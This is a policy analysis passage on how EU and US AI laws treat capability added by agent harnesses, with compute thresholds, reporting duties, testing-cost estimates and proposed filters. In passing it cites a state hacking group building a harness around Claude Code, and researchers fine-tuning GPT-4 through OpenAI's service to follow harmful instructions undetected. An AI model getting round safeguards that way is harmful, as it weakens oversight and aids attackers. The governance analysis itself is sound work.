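The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they suggest that the Commission raise it or consider thresholds based on capability. They worry that the threshold will catch too many models. Gains from harnesses raise the opposite worry, that it will miss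 a model that ends up in a very capable system.

### The one-third rule

A builder can become a model provider by changing someone else's model enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes one if

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{orig}},$$

where $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the training compute used for the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the compute used to train the original. A builder that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

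For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold is $10^{25}$. By its own estimate, Cursor used about three times Moonshot's compute, which is nine times the corresponding threshold. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 fall far below the threshold, since fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Harness code, retrieval and larger inference budgets involve no training, so they count as zero however much capability they add.

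The threshold is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then they mostly have to document just the modification. For a model with systemic risk, however, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states that a company that becomes the provider of a modified version takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. Crossing the threshold therefore takes such a company from no model duties to the full set, which it can avoid by keeping its retraining just below one-third.

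The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later work by the original provider, including fine-tuning for a specialized purpose, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle however much compute it uses. If a developer greatly improves its own model after release, the law relies on the developer's duty to update the existing report.

### Documents for high-risk systems

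Under the AI Act, the most detailed description of a system is the technical documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV require for high-risk systems. The provider has to explain how the components fit together, how it tested the system, and which later changes it has already planned. Article 12 adds automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. For an agent, these requirements should cover much of the harness. But Gertler and colleagues point out that none of the enacted laws they reviewed prescribes a common record of the harness, or a common way to apply these duties when the harness changes and the model stays the same.

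The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, mostly regardless of their capability. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan as high-risk. A coding agent usually has only transparency duties under the Act, with further duties under the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products) if its code goes into such products. A recruitment agent on a modest model will therefore need a full technical file, while a coding agent that is good at finding exploitable flaws may not. This makes sense for rules meant to protect job applicants and borrowers, but they were not designed to detect frontier capability that a harness adds.

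General-purpose agents are hard to fit into this scheme. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that assessing risk under the Act requires a stable intended purpose, and that "helping users" is too broad to be one. Any narrower purpose would misdescribe an agent that is valuable because it does whatever its user needs. The argument is much weaker for an agent sold only to sort job applications, because its purpose is clear even if some of its actions are hard to predict.

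The provider of a high-risk system has to keep the file current, and a *substantial modification* can require a fresh assessment. Agents make it harder to tell what counts as a substantial modification because they accumulate memory and adapt while running. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

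The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. For now, the EU therefore gets information about harnesses mainly through its rules for models.

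### What the Code of Practice requires about harnesses

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A recital in its Safety and Security chapter says that the chapter applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But the next sentence says that the assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs. These cover the harness and the inference budget, although the recital doesn't use those terms. The chapter's glossary also counts copies of a model with access to different tools as different versions.

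Before release, a signatory has to send the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for models, a *Model Report*. The evaluations behind it must use state-of-the-art elicitation, with suitable scaffolding, tools and inference compute. At a minimum, the developer has to match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario
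- the way people are expected to use the model, such as in an equivalent harness with equivalent tools

Expected use includes systems planned for the model, as well as systems that already run on similar models if the developer knows about them and can't rule out similar use. A test of hacking ability capped at 10 million tokens would fall short of what the chapter requires if the developer's own risk scenario involved attackers who could use 100 million. But the developer writes that scenario, so if it assumes weaker attackers, a weaker test will be enough.

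In the Model Report, the developer must explain how evaluators elicited the model, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and state its assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. It must also justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for imperfect elicitation and for capability gains after the test, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office would learn far more about the test harness from a report that met these requirements than the public usually learns from system cards. The public may see much less, because the developer only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

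The chapter covers more of the system when the product is the developer's own. Monitoring after release must cover the model inside any system the developer provides, and the Model Report must contain the system prompt. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a set of proposed criteria for judging these documents, interprets the system prompt requirement as covering the prompts of all the developer's systems that use the model.

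### When a Model Report has to change

A signatory must update its report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter lists examples of such grounds, including a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute, and a material change in how people build the model into systems. It also lists serious incidents, near misses, and developments that cast doubt on the original evaluations.

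If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update. A developer must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

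Under these rules, a developer can't treat a large improvement to its own harness as irrelevant to its model report. If a new feature improved a model's hacking ability as much as one feature raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the developer would have to reassess the model before customers could use it with that feature. A higher puzzle score alone would hardly undermine a safety case.

Improvements by outsiders are harder to cover. The chapter suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media, where a developer could find a published harness like Land's. It also requires a description of how systems integrate the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", so a developer that never sees a builder's code may have little to describe.

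### Missing guidance on agents

Much depends on how regulators interpret words such as "foreseeable" and "material". Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools, and that its help desk described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati were still asking in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* what a developer must do to assess foreseeable integrations of its model into agents.

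Gardhouse and Oueslati also ask who is responsible when interactions between agents cause harm but no single output is harmful. The code lists collusion and interactions with other AI systems among its sources of risk, but they find no guidance on how to reduce that risk or whether model developers must. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, since a developer could follow the code's instructions on elicitation and still test only one agent at a time.

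Faroldi objects more broadly that the rules for general-purpose models still depend on foreseeing harms before deployment, and that filtering inputs and outputs can't stop an agent whose individual steps look harmless. He is right about filters, but the code doesn't rely on them alone. It also calls for monitoring after release and for new assessments when tools or integrations change, and its examples of safeguards include identification and incident monitoring for agents. Whether these measures work will depend on how quickly developers learn what others have built.

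### Who supervises a system

The Omnibus also changed who checks compliance. Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the law, gives the AI Office exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both. That authority now also covers cases where the model and the system come from separate companies within one undertaking, such as a corporate group. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

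CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions. National authorities supervise systems covered by certain product-safety laws, some high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions. They also supervise companies that use a system but don't belong to the group that provides it.

Claude Code and Codex should therefore come under the AI Office, which also receives reports on the models inside them. An independent company's agent built on Claude would normally come under a national authority, which doesn't routinely receive those reports. The boundary can be odd. Since SpaceX bought Cursor, the code editor would seem to come under the AI Office when it runs on a model from SpaceX's AI division, but not when it runs on Claude. The change puts one regulator in charge of both model and harness for the largest developers'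 own products, but does not create a new duty to report on either.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but not the computation used to answer users.

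A company that trains such a model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. All developers covered by the law have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

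A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could count major new tools or much more inference compute as substantial modifications. But a new harness leaves the weights unchanged, so the more natural reading is that it does not modify the model. The EU code, by contrast, names tools and inference compute.

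New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and it also focuses on large developers of frontier models, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under both laws, building a harness around someone else's model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer.

Some state rules do attach to systems. Gertler and colleagues cite Colorado's SB 26-189, which requires developers to provide documentation for automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it applies based on how the system is used.

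The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | What the report describes | What forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Release of a model above about $10^{23}$ FLOP | Model provider | The model | Changes to the documented facts |
| EU, systemic risk (under the code) | Training above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | Model provider | The model, its risks and how evaluators elicited it | Material changes, including to tools, inference compute or integrations; six-monthly for top models |
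| EU, high-risk system (from 2027) | A high-risk use | System provider | The system and its components | Changes to the system |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model above $10^{26}$ operations | Model developer | The model and, for large developers, its risk assessments | A new or substantially modified model |

### A small firm's cyber-research agent

Suppose a ten-person firm sells an agent that searches customers' software for flaws and writes trial exploits to confirm them. The firm rents a frontier model, trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, from a large developer that has signed the EU code. The firm has not retrained the model, but it has built a harness with a debugger, a searchable store of published exploits, and a budget of 50 million tokens per task. In the firm's private tests, the agent completes attacks that the developer had reported the model could not complete.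 The firm sells the agent in the EU, California and New York.

In the EU, the firm is the provider of an AI system. It uses no compute to retrain the model, so the one-third rule does not make it a model provider. Finding flaws in software is probably not a high-risk use, so the firm would not need a technical file even after 2027. It may have transparency duties, and the Cyber Resilience Act may apply to the product. But Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only model providers have to address misuse, while providers of agents face general cybersecurity requirements. The firm does not have to tell the AI Office or the model's developer what its tests found.

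The developer has to file the Model Report, and it should already have tested the model with tools and budgets like the firm's if it could reasonably have foreseen them. If the developer learns of the firm's results, it probably has to reassess the model and update the report, because those results cast doubt on its original evaluation. If someone uses the agent in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The code also asks developers to tell builders about channels for reporting incidents, but a surprising test result doesn't count as an incident.

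The firm has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. The developer published its transparency report at release and does not have to publish another when a customer builds a harness around the model. If a critical safety incident followed, the developer would have to report it. The firm could also report it through California's public reporting channel, but would not have to. The same will be largely true in New York from January.

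The firm therefore has no duty to report the new capability, and the developer, which does have that duty, may not know about it. The developer could partly address this by contract, for example by requiring customers who build security products to share such results. It could also notice the agent's activity in the requests it receives, though these may look like ordinary security research.

Small changes to the example would change the legal outcome. If the developer sold the same agent itself, it would have to monitor the model inside that product, and the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product. The developer would also have to assess the harness before release if the harness materially changed what the model could do. If the firm instead downloaded an open-weight model with systemic risk and retrained it with more than a third of the original compute, it would take on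 the EU's full systemic-risk duties, even if the retraining added less hacking ability than the harness had.

### A harness that matches five times the training compute

Now take a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and give it a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some benchmark. To reach the same score without the harness, a model would need

$$5 \times (3 \times 10^{25}) = 1.5 \times 10^{26}$$

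The original model's $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of training is below California's threshold of $10^{26}$, but multiplying it by the gain gives a figure above the threshold. Any gain greater than $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25}) \approx 3.3$ would have been enough.

The harness does not change the model's legal position. The model's training compute is still $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but too low for SB 53 to apply. If the developer had instead reached a similar score with more than $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP and the model would have counted as a frontier model under SB 53. These laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, but a harness can raise capability without adding training compute.

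The gain of 5 holds for one benchmark, so it does not make the smaller model equivalent to the larger one in general. On a task that needs knowledge the smaller model lacks, or one with few steps for a harness to manage, the gain could be close to 1, which would leave the smaller model at about $3 \times 10^{25}$. The larger model would probably keep its advantage on most tasks that the harness does not help with.

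The comparison also gives a harness to only one of the two models. The larger model might pull ahead again if it were put in the same harness. If the harness were worth a factor of 5 to every model on every task, the threshold would still rank models correctly, and a legislature could allow for the gain by lowering the threshold to $2 \times 10^{25}$. But gains vary with the model and the task, and a change of harness that helps one model can hurt another.

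The gain may also depend on the user's budget. If the harness works by making many extra model calls, a user who can't afford them won't get the gain.

Legislators can change the thresholds. The Commission can also update the EU's, and SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. A lower threshold would bring more models under the rules and give regulators a report on the model in this example. The report would not identify which harness had produced the gain or who was using it.

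## Reporting duties on deployed systems and their cost

The ten-person firm with the cyber-research agent has test results that neither the regulator nor the model's developer has seen. A duty to report on deployed systems would require the firm to disclose them. But a broad duty would also apply to thousands of firms whose agents do only what their models could already do.

### The case for a duty on builders

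The builder of an agent chooses its tools, permissions and inference budget, and can test them together with the model. The model's developer has to guess at these choices before releasing the model. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the model, the harness and the permissions may all have contributed, and the builder is best placed to work out how.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine whether the law should regulate builders directly. They count a company that only adds a harness as a downstream developer. If builders had direct duties, a regulator could act directly against a risky modification instead of relying on the model's developer. Well-meaning builders would know what the law expects of them. Even a light duty, such as registration, would help the regulator understand the market.

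Rules that apply only to model developers are also easy to undermine. Williams and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened models' safety training. In another, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the service's checks did not catch them. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company from doing.

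Aviation has a similar problem with modified products. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a Supplemental Type Certificate, which covers both the part and its effect on the whole aircraft. The comparison supports testing the model and harness together. It is less useful for estimating cost, because builders change harnesses far more often than airlines refit aircraft.

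Builders may also be unable to run the tests. A firm that rents a model can't examine its weights and normally gets the version that refuses dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues add that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

### Two proposals for a narrow duty

Goemans and colleagues would give system providers a role in frontier safety only where integration adds significant capability. Their example is a coding assistant or general-purpose agent that is much more capable than its base model. Its provider could run evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do, especially if it designed the system for coding, machine-learning research or cybersecurity. The model's developer could help by publishing a detailed model card explaining what its own tests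 covered.

Williams and colleagues offer a test for deciding who falls under the duty. The original model must already be subject to regulation. The builder must then either have knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or have some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. A regulator could list signs of such a risk:

- a warning from the model's developer
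- much better performance than the original model on tasks relevant to high-risk domains
- a large amount of computation spent on the modification, perhaps 10% of the threshold that brought the original model under the rules

Builders covered by the test would have to register with an authority and show either that their changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with it. The cyber-research firm would probably be covered because of its test results, even though it used no compute for retraining.

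The two papers differ on timing. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on model developers, and regulate builders only if modified models still caused enough harm. Goemans and colleagues warn that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. They want governments to prepare now, but don't claim that every measure is ready to use. Both papers have authors from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so their agreement on a narrow duty is not fully independent. They also agree that it would be hard to find the few builders who matter among so many.

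### How many systems there are

The EU code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. No comparable count exists of the systems built on those companies' models. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models and grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. They also cite the Hugging Face Hub, which hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified copies of others.

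Neither figure counts agents, since an Azure customer may run fifty systems or none, and the Hub's total includes models but not harnesses. The index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers only prominent agents, lists 30. The number of systems subject to reporting could therefore range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, depending on the definition. Even the 2023 Azure figure is 1,200 times the upper end of the drafters' range, which is 15 companies.

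The boundaries between systems are also becoming harder to define. *Harness Engineering* found that coding harnesses had become platforms by mid-2026, with plug-ins and marketplaces to distribute them. Some software presents a whole agent to customers as if it were a model, and one product runs eleven vendors' harnesses behind a single interface. A product with ten optional plug-ins has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible configurations. A reporting law would have to specify whether the vendor, the plug-in authors or the customer is responsible for each configuration.

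### How often harnesses change

A report on a system can also go out of date quickly. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code averaged 10 to 12, and OpenHands CLI averaged 1.5. VS Code, Microsoft's mature code editor, averaged 0.8.

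These counts seem to include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but fewer than 50 were stable versions, which is about one and a half a week. Many users still get changes they didn't choose, because most of these tools update automatically or press users to upgrade.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code with the same open-weight, 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases reached the peak. Token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase the paper's abstract rounds up to "nearly double".

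In one case, token use rose by 52% between two versions released a day apart, while the success rate stayed at 26%. The update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool results to the model. It passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software worked but did not measure how well the agent performed.

The study gives each side some support. A harness can change substantially while the model stays the same, and a report on the model would not record the change. But a duty to report on every release would have produced 35 reports in a few months without revealing any clear improvement in bug fixing, and most of them would soon have been out of date. Requiring reports only when capability changed would avoid much of this work.

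The lack of a trend does not rule out a slow improvement of a few points. The two runs of each release differed on 12.3% of outcomes, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a release's average score. The scores of 35 identical releases would then span about 10 points by chance. The actual span was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ. The time limit may also have hidden gains from later versions, which took more turns per task.

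Other harness edits have clearly helped. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes harnesses that revise themselves based on failed runs. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the revised harness raised the pass rate on command-line tasks from 42.2% to 53.9%. It got the agent to create required files earlier and redirected it after long, unproductive use of tools. A regulator could not have predicted this improvement from the number or size of the edits.

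### What the tests would cost

The number of task attempts in a test programme is

$$N = m \times h \times b \times r \times n,$$

for $m$ models, $h$ harnesses per model, $b$ inference budgets, $r$ runs of each combination and $n$ tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a large public testing project that can supply a price. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average price was therefore

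$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{21{,}730} \approx \$1.84 \text{ per attempt}.$$

Suppose a regulator wants each system tested on 200 tasks at three inference budgets, with five runs at each budget. One system would need 3,000 attempts, which would cost about $5,500 if the budgets were all close to the leaderboard's. But a test for dangerous capabilities should include much larger budgets. If the second and third budgets were 10 and 100 times the first, and the agents used them fully, the cost would be

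$$200 \times 5 \times (1 + 10 + 100) \times \$1.84 \approx \$204{,}000.$$

The table applies both versions to larger groups. The last row uses the Azure figure and assumes one system per organisation.

| Systems tested | Three similar budgets | Budgets of 1, 10 and 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| One system | $5,500 | $204,000 |
| Five models in ten harnesses each | $276,000 | $10.2 million |
| 18,000 systems | $99 million | $3.7 billion |

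The largest budget accounts for 90% of the cost of the more expensive version. An evaluator can estimate scores at the smaller budgets from the same long runs, as METR does, but this saves only the remaining 10%. Retesting affects the cost more. Qwen Code has about 80 stable releases a year, so fully testing every release would cost about $440,000 a year with similar budgets and $16 million with the larger ones.

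Prices vary so much that these totals could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software, one run of 555 tasks cost $191 with Claude Opus 5 and $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna, or about 34 cents and 1 cent per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that one run of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, could cost up to $2,829 before any discount for reused text. These prices cover calls to models but not the staff who write the tasks, connect each harness to the test and read the failed runs.

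Researchers already limit this kind of testing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later version of the leaderboard's data, which covers 29,923 attempts across 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing because the tests are expensive.

A small screening test would be much cheaper. Running 50 tasks twice, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did for each release, would cost $184 at the leaderboard's average price. Given the run-to-run variation in their data, such a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a jump of about 10 points between two releases. A builder could screen every stable release this way and run the full test only after a large change. The screen would still need tasks relevant to the danger, since a steady score on bug fixing is weak evidence about hacking ability.

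### Filters that could narrow coverage

Testing one system is affordable, but testing all of them is very expensive, so a system-level duty would need a filter to limit which systems it covers. The table shows how five filters would apply to four kinds of system: the small firm's cyber-research agent, Johan Land's puzzle solver, a large vendor's sales agent, and the harness that the state group GTG-1002 built around Claude Code.

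| Filter | Cyber agent | Land's system | Sales agent | State group's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for hacking, coding or AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Many users or high revenue | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can run code or change outside systems | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| High inference spending per task | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Large measured gain over the model's report | Yes | Yes, on puzzles | No | Unknown |

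An advantage of filtering by *domain* is that a builder knows an agent's domain before any testing. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on its field of use, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A regulator can learn much less from its internal design, because most agents use the same basic loop. But a filter for hacking tools would miss a general-purpose agent that turned out to be good at hacking, and GTG-1002 started from an ordinary coding product. Adding all coding agents would cover that case but would also bring in a very large market.

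A threshold based on users or revenue is easy to apply and spares firms that can't afford the tests, but Williams and colleagues call a builder's size a poor proxy for risk. Size is a reasonable guide to how many people an ordinary fault could harm, but a size threshold would exempt both the cyber-research firm and Land while covering the sales agent.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, classify agents by the actions they can take on their own, such as running code, making payments or changing system settings. Two of them work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. They designed the framework to help organisations manage their own agents. They argue that assessing each system in detail is unsustainable, whereas a short list of actions lets low-risk systems through with fewer checks. They classify by action rather than by named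 tool because many tools do the same job and one tool can allow many actions.

Permissions are a good filter for accident risk, since an agent without access to payments can't make a mistaken one, but they are a weaker guide to capability gains. Nearly every coding agent can run code, so the filter would exclude few of them, while Land's system outperformed its models with almost no permissions. Customers also often set the permissions themselves, so the same product could pass the filter in one office but not in another.

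A reporting rule based on inference spending would cover Land's system, which cost far more per puzzle than GPT-5.2 alone. Williams and colleagues think a rise in inference cost is probably a good proxy for some risks. But high spending can also reflect waste or an expensive model. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which costs varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 cost 40 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and scored only two points higher. Counting tokens instead of dollars would remove the effect of prices, but Qwen Code's later releases would still look more capable than they were.

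The most direct filter is the measured gain over the results in the model's own report, but a builder can measure that gain only by doing the testing that the filter is supposed to limit. The "reason to believe" condition from Williams and colleagues would avoid this problem by applying the duty only to builders who already have evidence of a large gain. The cyber-research firm would then have to report the results it already holds. But other firms would have a reason not to test, since without results they would have nothing to report.

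A regulator could reduce that incentive with a two-stage rule. Companies that build products for hacking or AI research would have to run a small screening test if the product can run code. Only those whose products showed a large gain would have to do full testing and file a report. Everyone else would report a gain only if they learned of one. The rule would still miss a general-purpose agent whose builder never looked for hacking ability. It would also depend on model developers sharing comparable tests, and perhaps a supervised way to run them without the model refusing.

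### Counting only gains larger than rerun noise

A gain should not trigger a report if running the same system again could have produced it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, put the standard deviation of single-run scores above 1.5 points. If two systems are equally good and each gets one run, their scores will differ by less than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

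about 95% of the time. A rule could therefore ignore any smaller gain.

A threshold based only on noise, however, can require more reporting from builders who test more carefully, because averaging more runs reduces the noise. With nine runs of each system, the threshold falls from 4.2 points to 1.4, so a builder might have to report a two-point gain that would go unreported after a single run. A builder could also avoid reporting even a large gain by testing on so few tasks that the gain stayed within the noise.

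It would be better to set a fixed threshold, such as 5 points, and require builders to show that their gain is below it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. With 500 tasks per run at $1.84 each, those runs would cost about $8,300 and $33,000 per system, respectively. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 5-point gain would take only about two runs.

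The 90% confidence intervals that Liu and Han reported for their larger task set show how such a rule might work. Suppose the developers of the four models had all reported scores from mini-SWE-agent, and for each model one builder then switched to Claude Code and another to OpenCode. The intervals would rule out a gain of more than 5 points in all eight cases, so no builder would have to report. If the developers had used OpenCode instead, the intervals for both Qwen models would not rule out such a gain after a switch to either of the other scaffolds, so four of the eight builders would have to report.

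The builders' products are the same in both cases, so a weak harness in the model's report can create a duty for other companies. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports an example of a weak baseline. When the team replaced its own harness with one that used Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on CORE-Bench that, after correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved. Any competent builder would have appeared to make a large gain over the earlier score.

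A noise rule is also risky for rare but dangerous successes. Suppose a model's report records no completions in ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and a builder's system completes it in three out of ten. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the chance of all three belonging to the builder's system would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{120}{1140} \approx 0.11.$$

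This difference is not significant by the usual standard, but a regulator would want to know about it. The rule is therefore reasonable for scores on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, but for the most serious capabilities, a first verified success should count by itself.

### Small firms, overlapping duties and builders who will not comply

A bill of $204,000 would be minor for a frontier developer but could exceed a ten-person firm's annual profit. Williams and colleagues expect direct regulation to fall hardest on small builders and keep some of them out of the market, which would strengthen large companies. They also doubt that there are enough experts to write and review thousands of *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the law required every builder to produce one, the quality of safety cases could fall.

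Shorter reports would reduce the burden. Williams and colleagues suggest that a builder could add its changes to the model developer's documents, or show that the modified model still meets the conditions of the original safety case. This report could be a few pages on the harness, its permissions and the screening result. The developer would have to supply enough detail for the builder to make the comparison, and may not want to publish exactly where its safety case would fail.

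In the EU, a new duty would add to many existing ones. Nannini and colleagues map eight other EU laws that can apply to an agent alongside the AI Act, including those on data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability. A coding agent that updates a bank's payment software could come under several of them. Builders would also duplicate each other's work, since a hundred firms that put the same model in the same open-source harness would each pay for nearly the same test. Sharing one result for each common pairing of model and harness would avoid most of this duplication, but somebody would have to keep the results current.

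Some of the most dangerous builders, such as criminal groups, will not report their harnesses, and a regulator may never learn of an open-weight model that runs on private machines. Firms may also ignore the law if compliance is expensive and enforcement is unlikely. Duties on model developers have some of the same limits, although a developer that hosts its model can at least cut off a user's account.

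A system-level duty could still be useful against criminals, because they often use products that legitimate firms have built. If the cyber-research firm reported its results, the model's developer could look for similar activity by other customers, and the authorities could warn the makers of vulnerable software. The firm could also check who was buying the agent. The duty would do little against a group that built everything in private.

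### Whether existing law is enough

Critics can reply that builders are already responsible for their products. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. They note that product liability, tort law (compensation for wrongful harm), data protection, consumer protection and sector rules often require system providers to manage risk. A company that sells a faulty sales agent can face claims or fines even if it never filed a report on the agent's capabilities.

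Tort law has some advantages over a reporting duty. It requires everyone to take reasonable care, so legislators don't have to predict each risk or define a "system" in advance, and firms that cause no harm pay no damages. Williams and colleagues also see problems with relying on tort law. An injured person may not know how the model and harness worked, which makes it hard to prove carelessness or show that it caused the harm. Courts develop the law slowly, and contracts between a developer and a builder can shift the cost from one to the other.

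Liability and sector law are probably enough for most business agents, where the likely harms are wrong invoices, leaked data or unfair decisions. They are less suited to the cyber-research agent. If a criminal used it for a major attack, the victims would have to show that the firm was responsible for someone else's crime, and a ten-person firm could not pay for much of the damage. The lawsuit would also come long after the firm saw test results that might have led the developer to restrict the model.

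## Reporting duties on companies, harness records and cloud providers

Testing every deployed system would cost too much, but regulators have cheaper ways to learn about capabilities added after training. They can ask the few companies that develop frontier models about everything those companies build and run. They can have builders describe their harnesses in a standard format, which requires no testing. They can also use the records that model and cloud providers already keep about their customers.

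### Duties on the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely in this way. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because the developers' products and methods keep changing.

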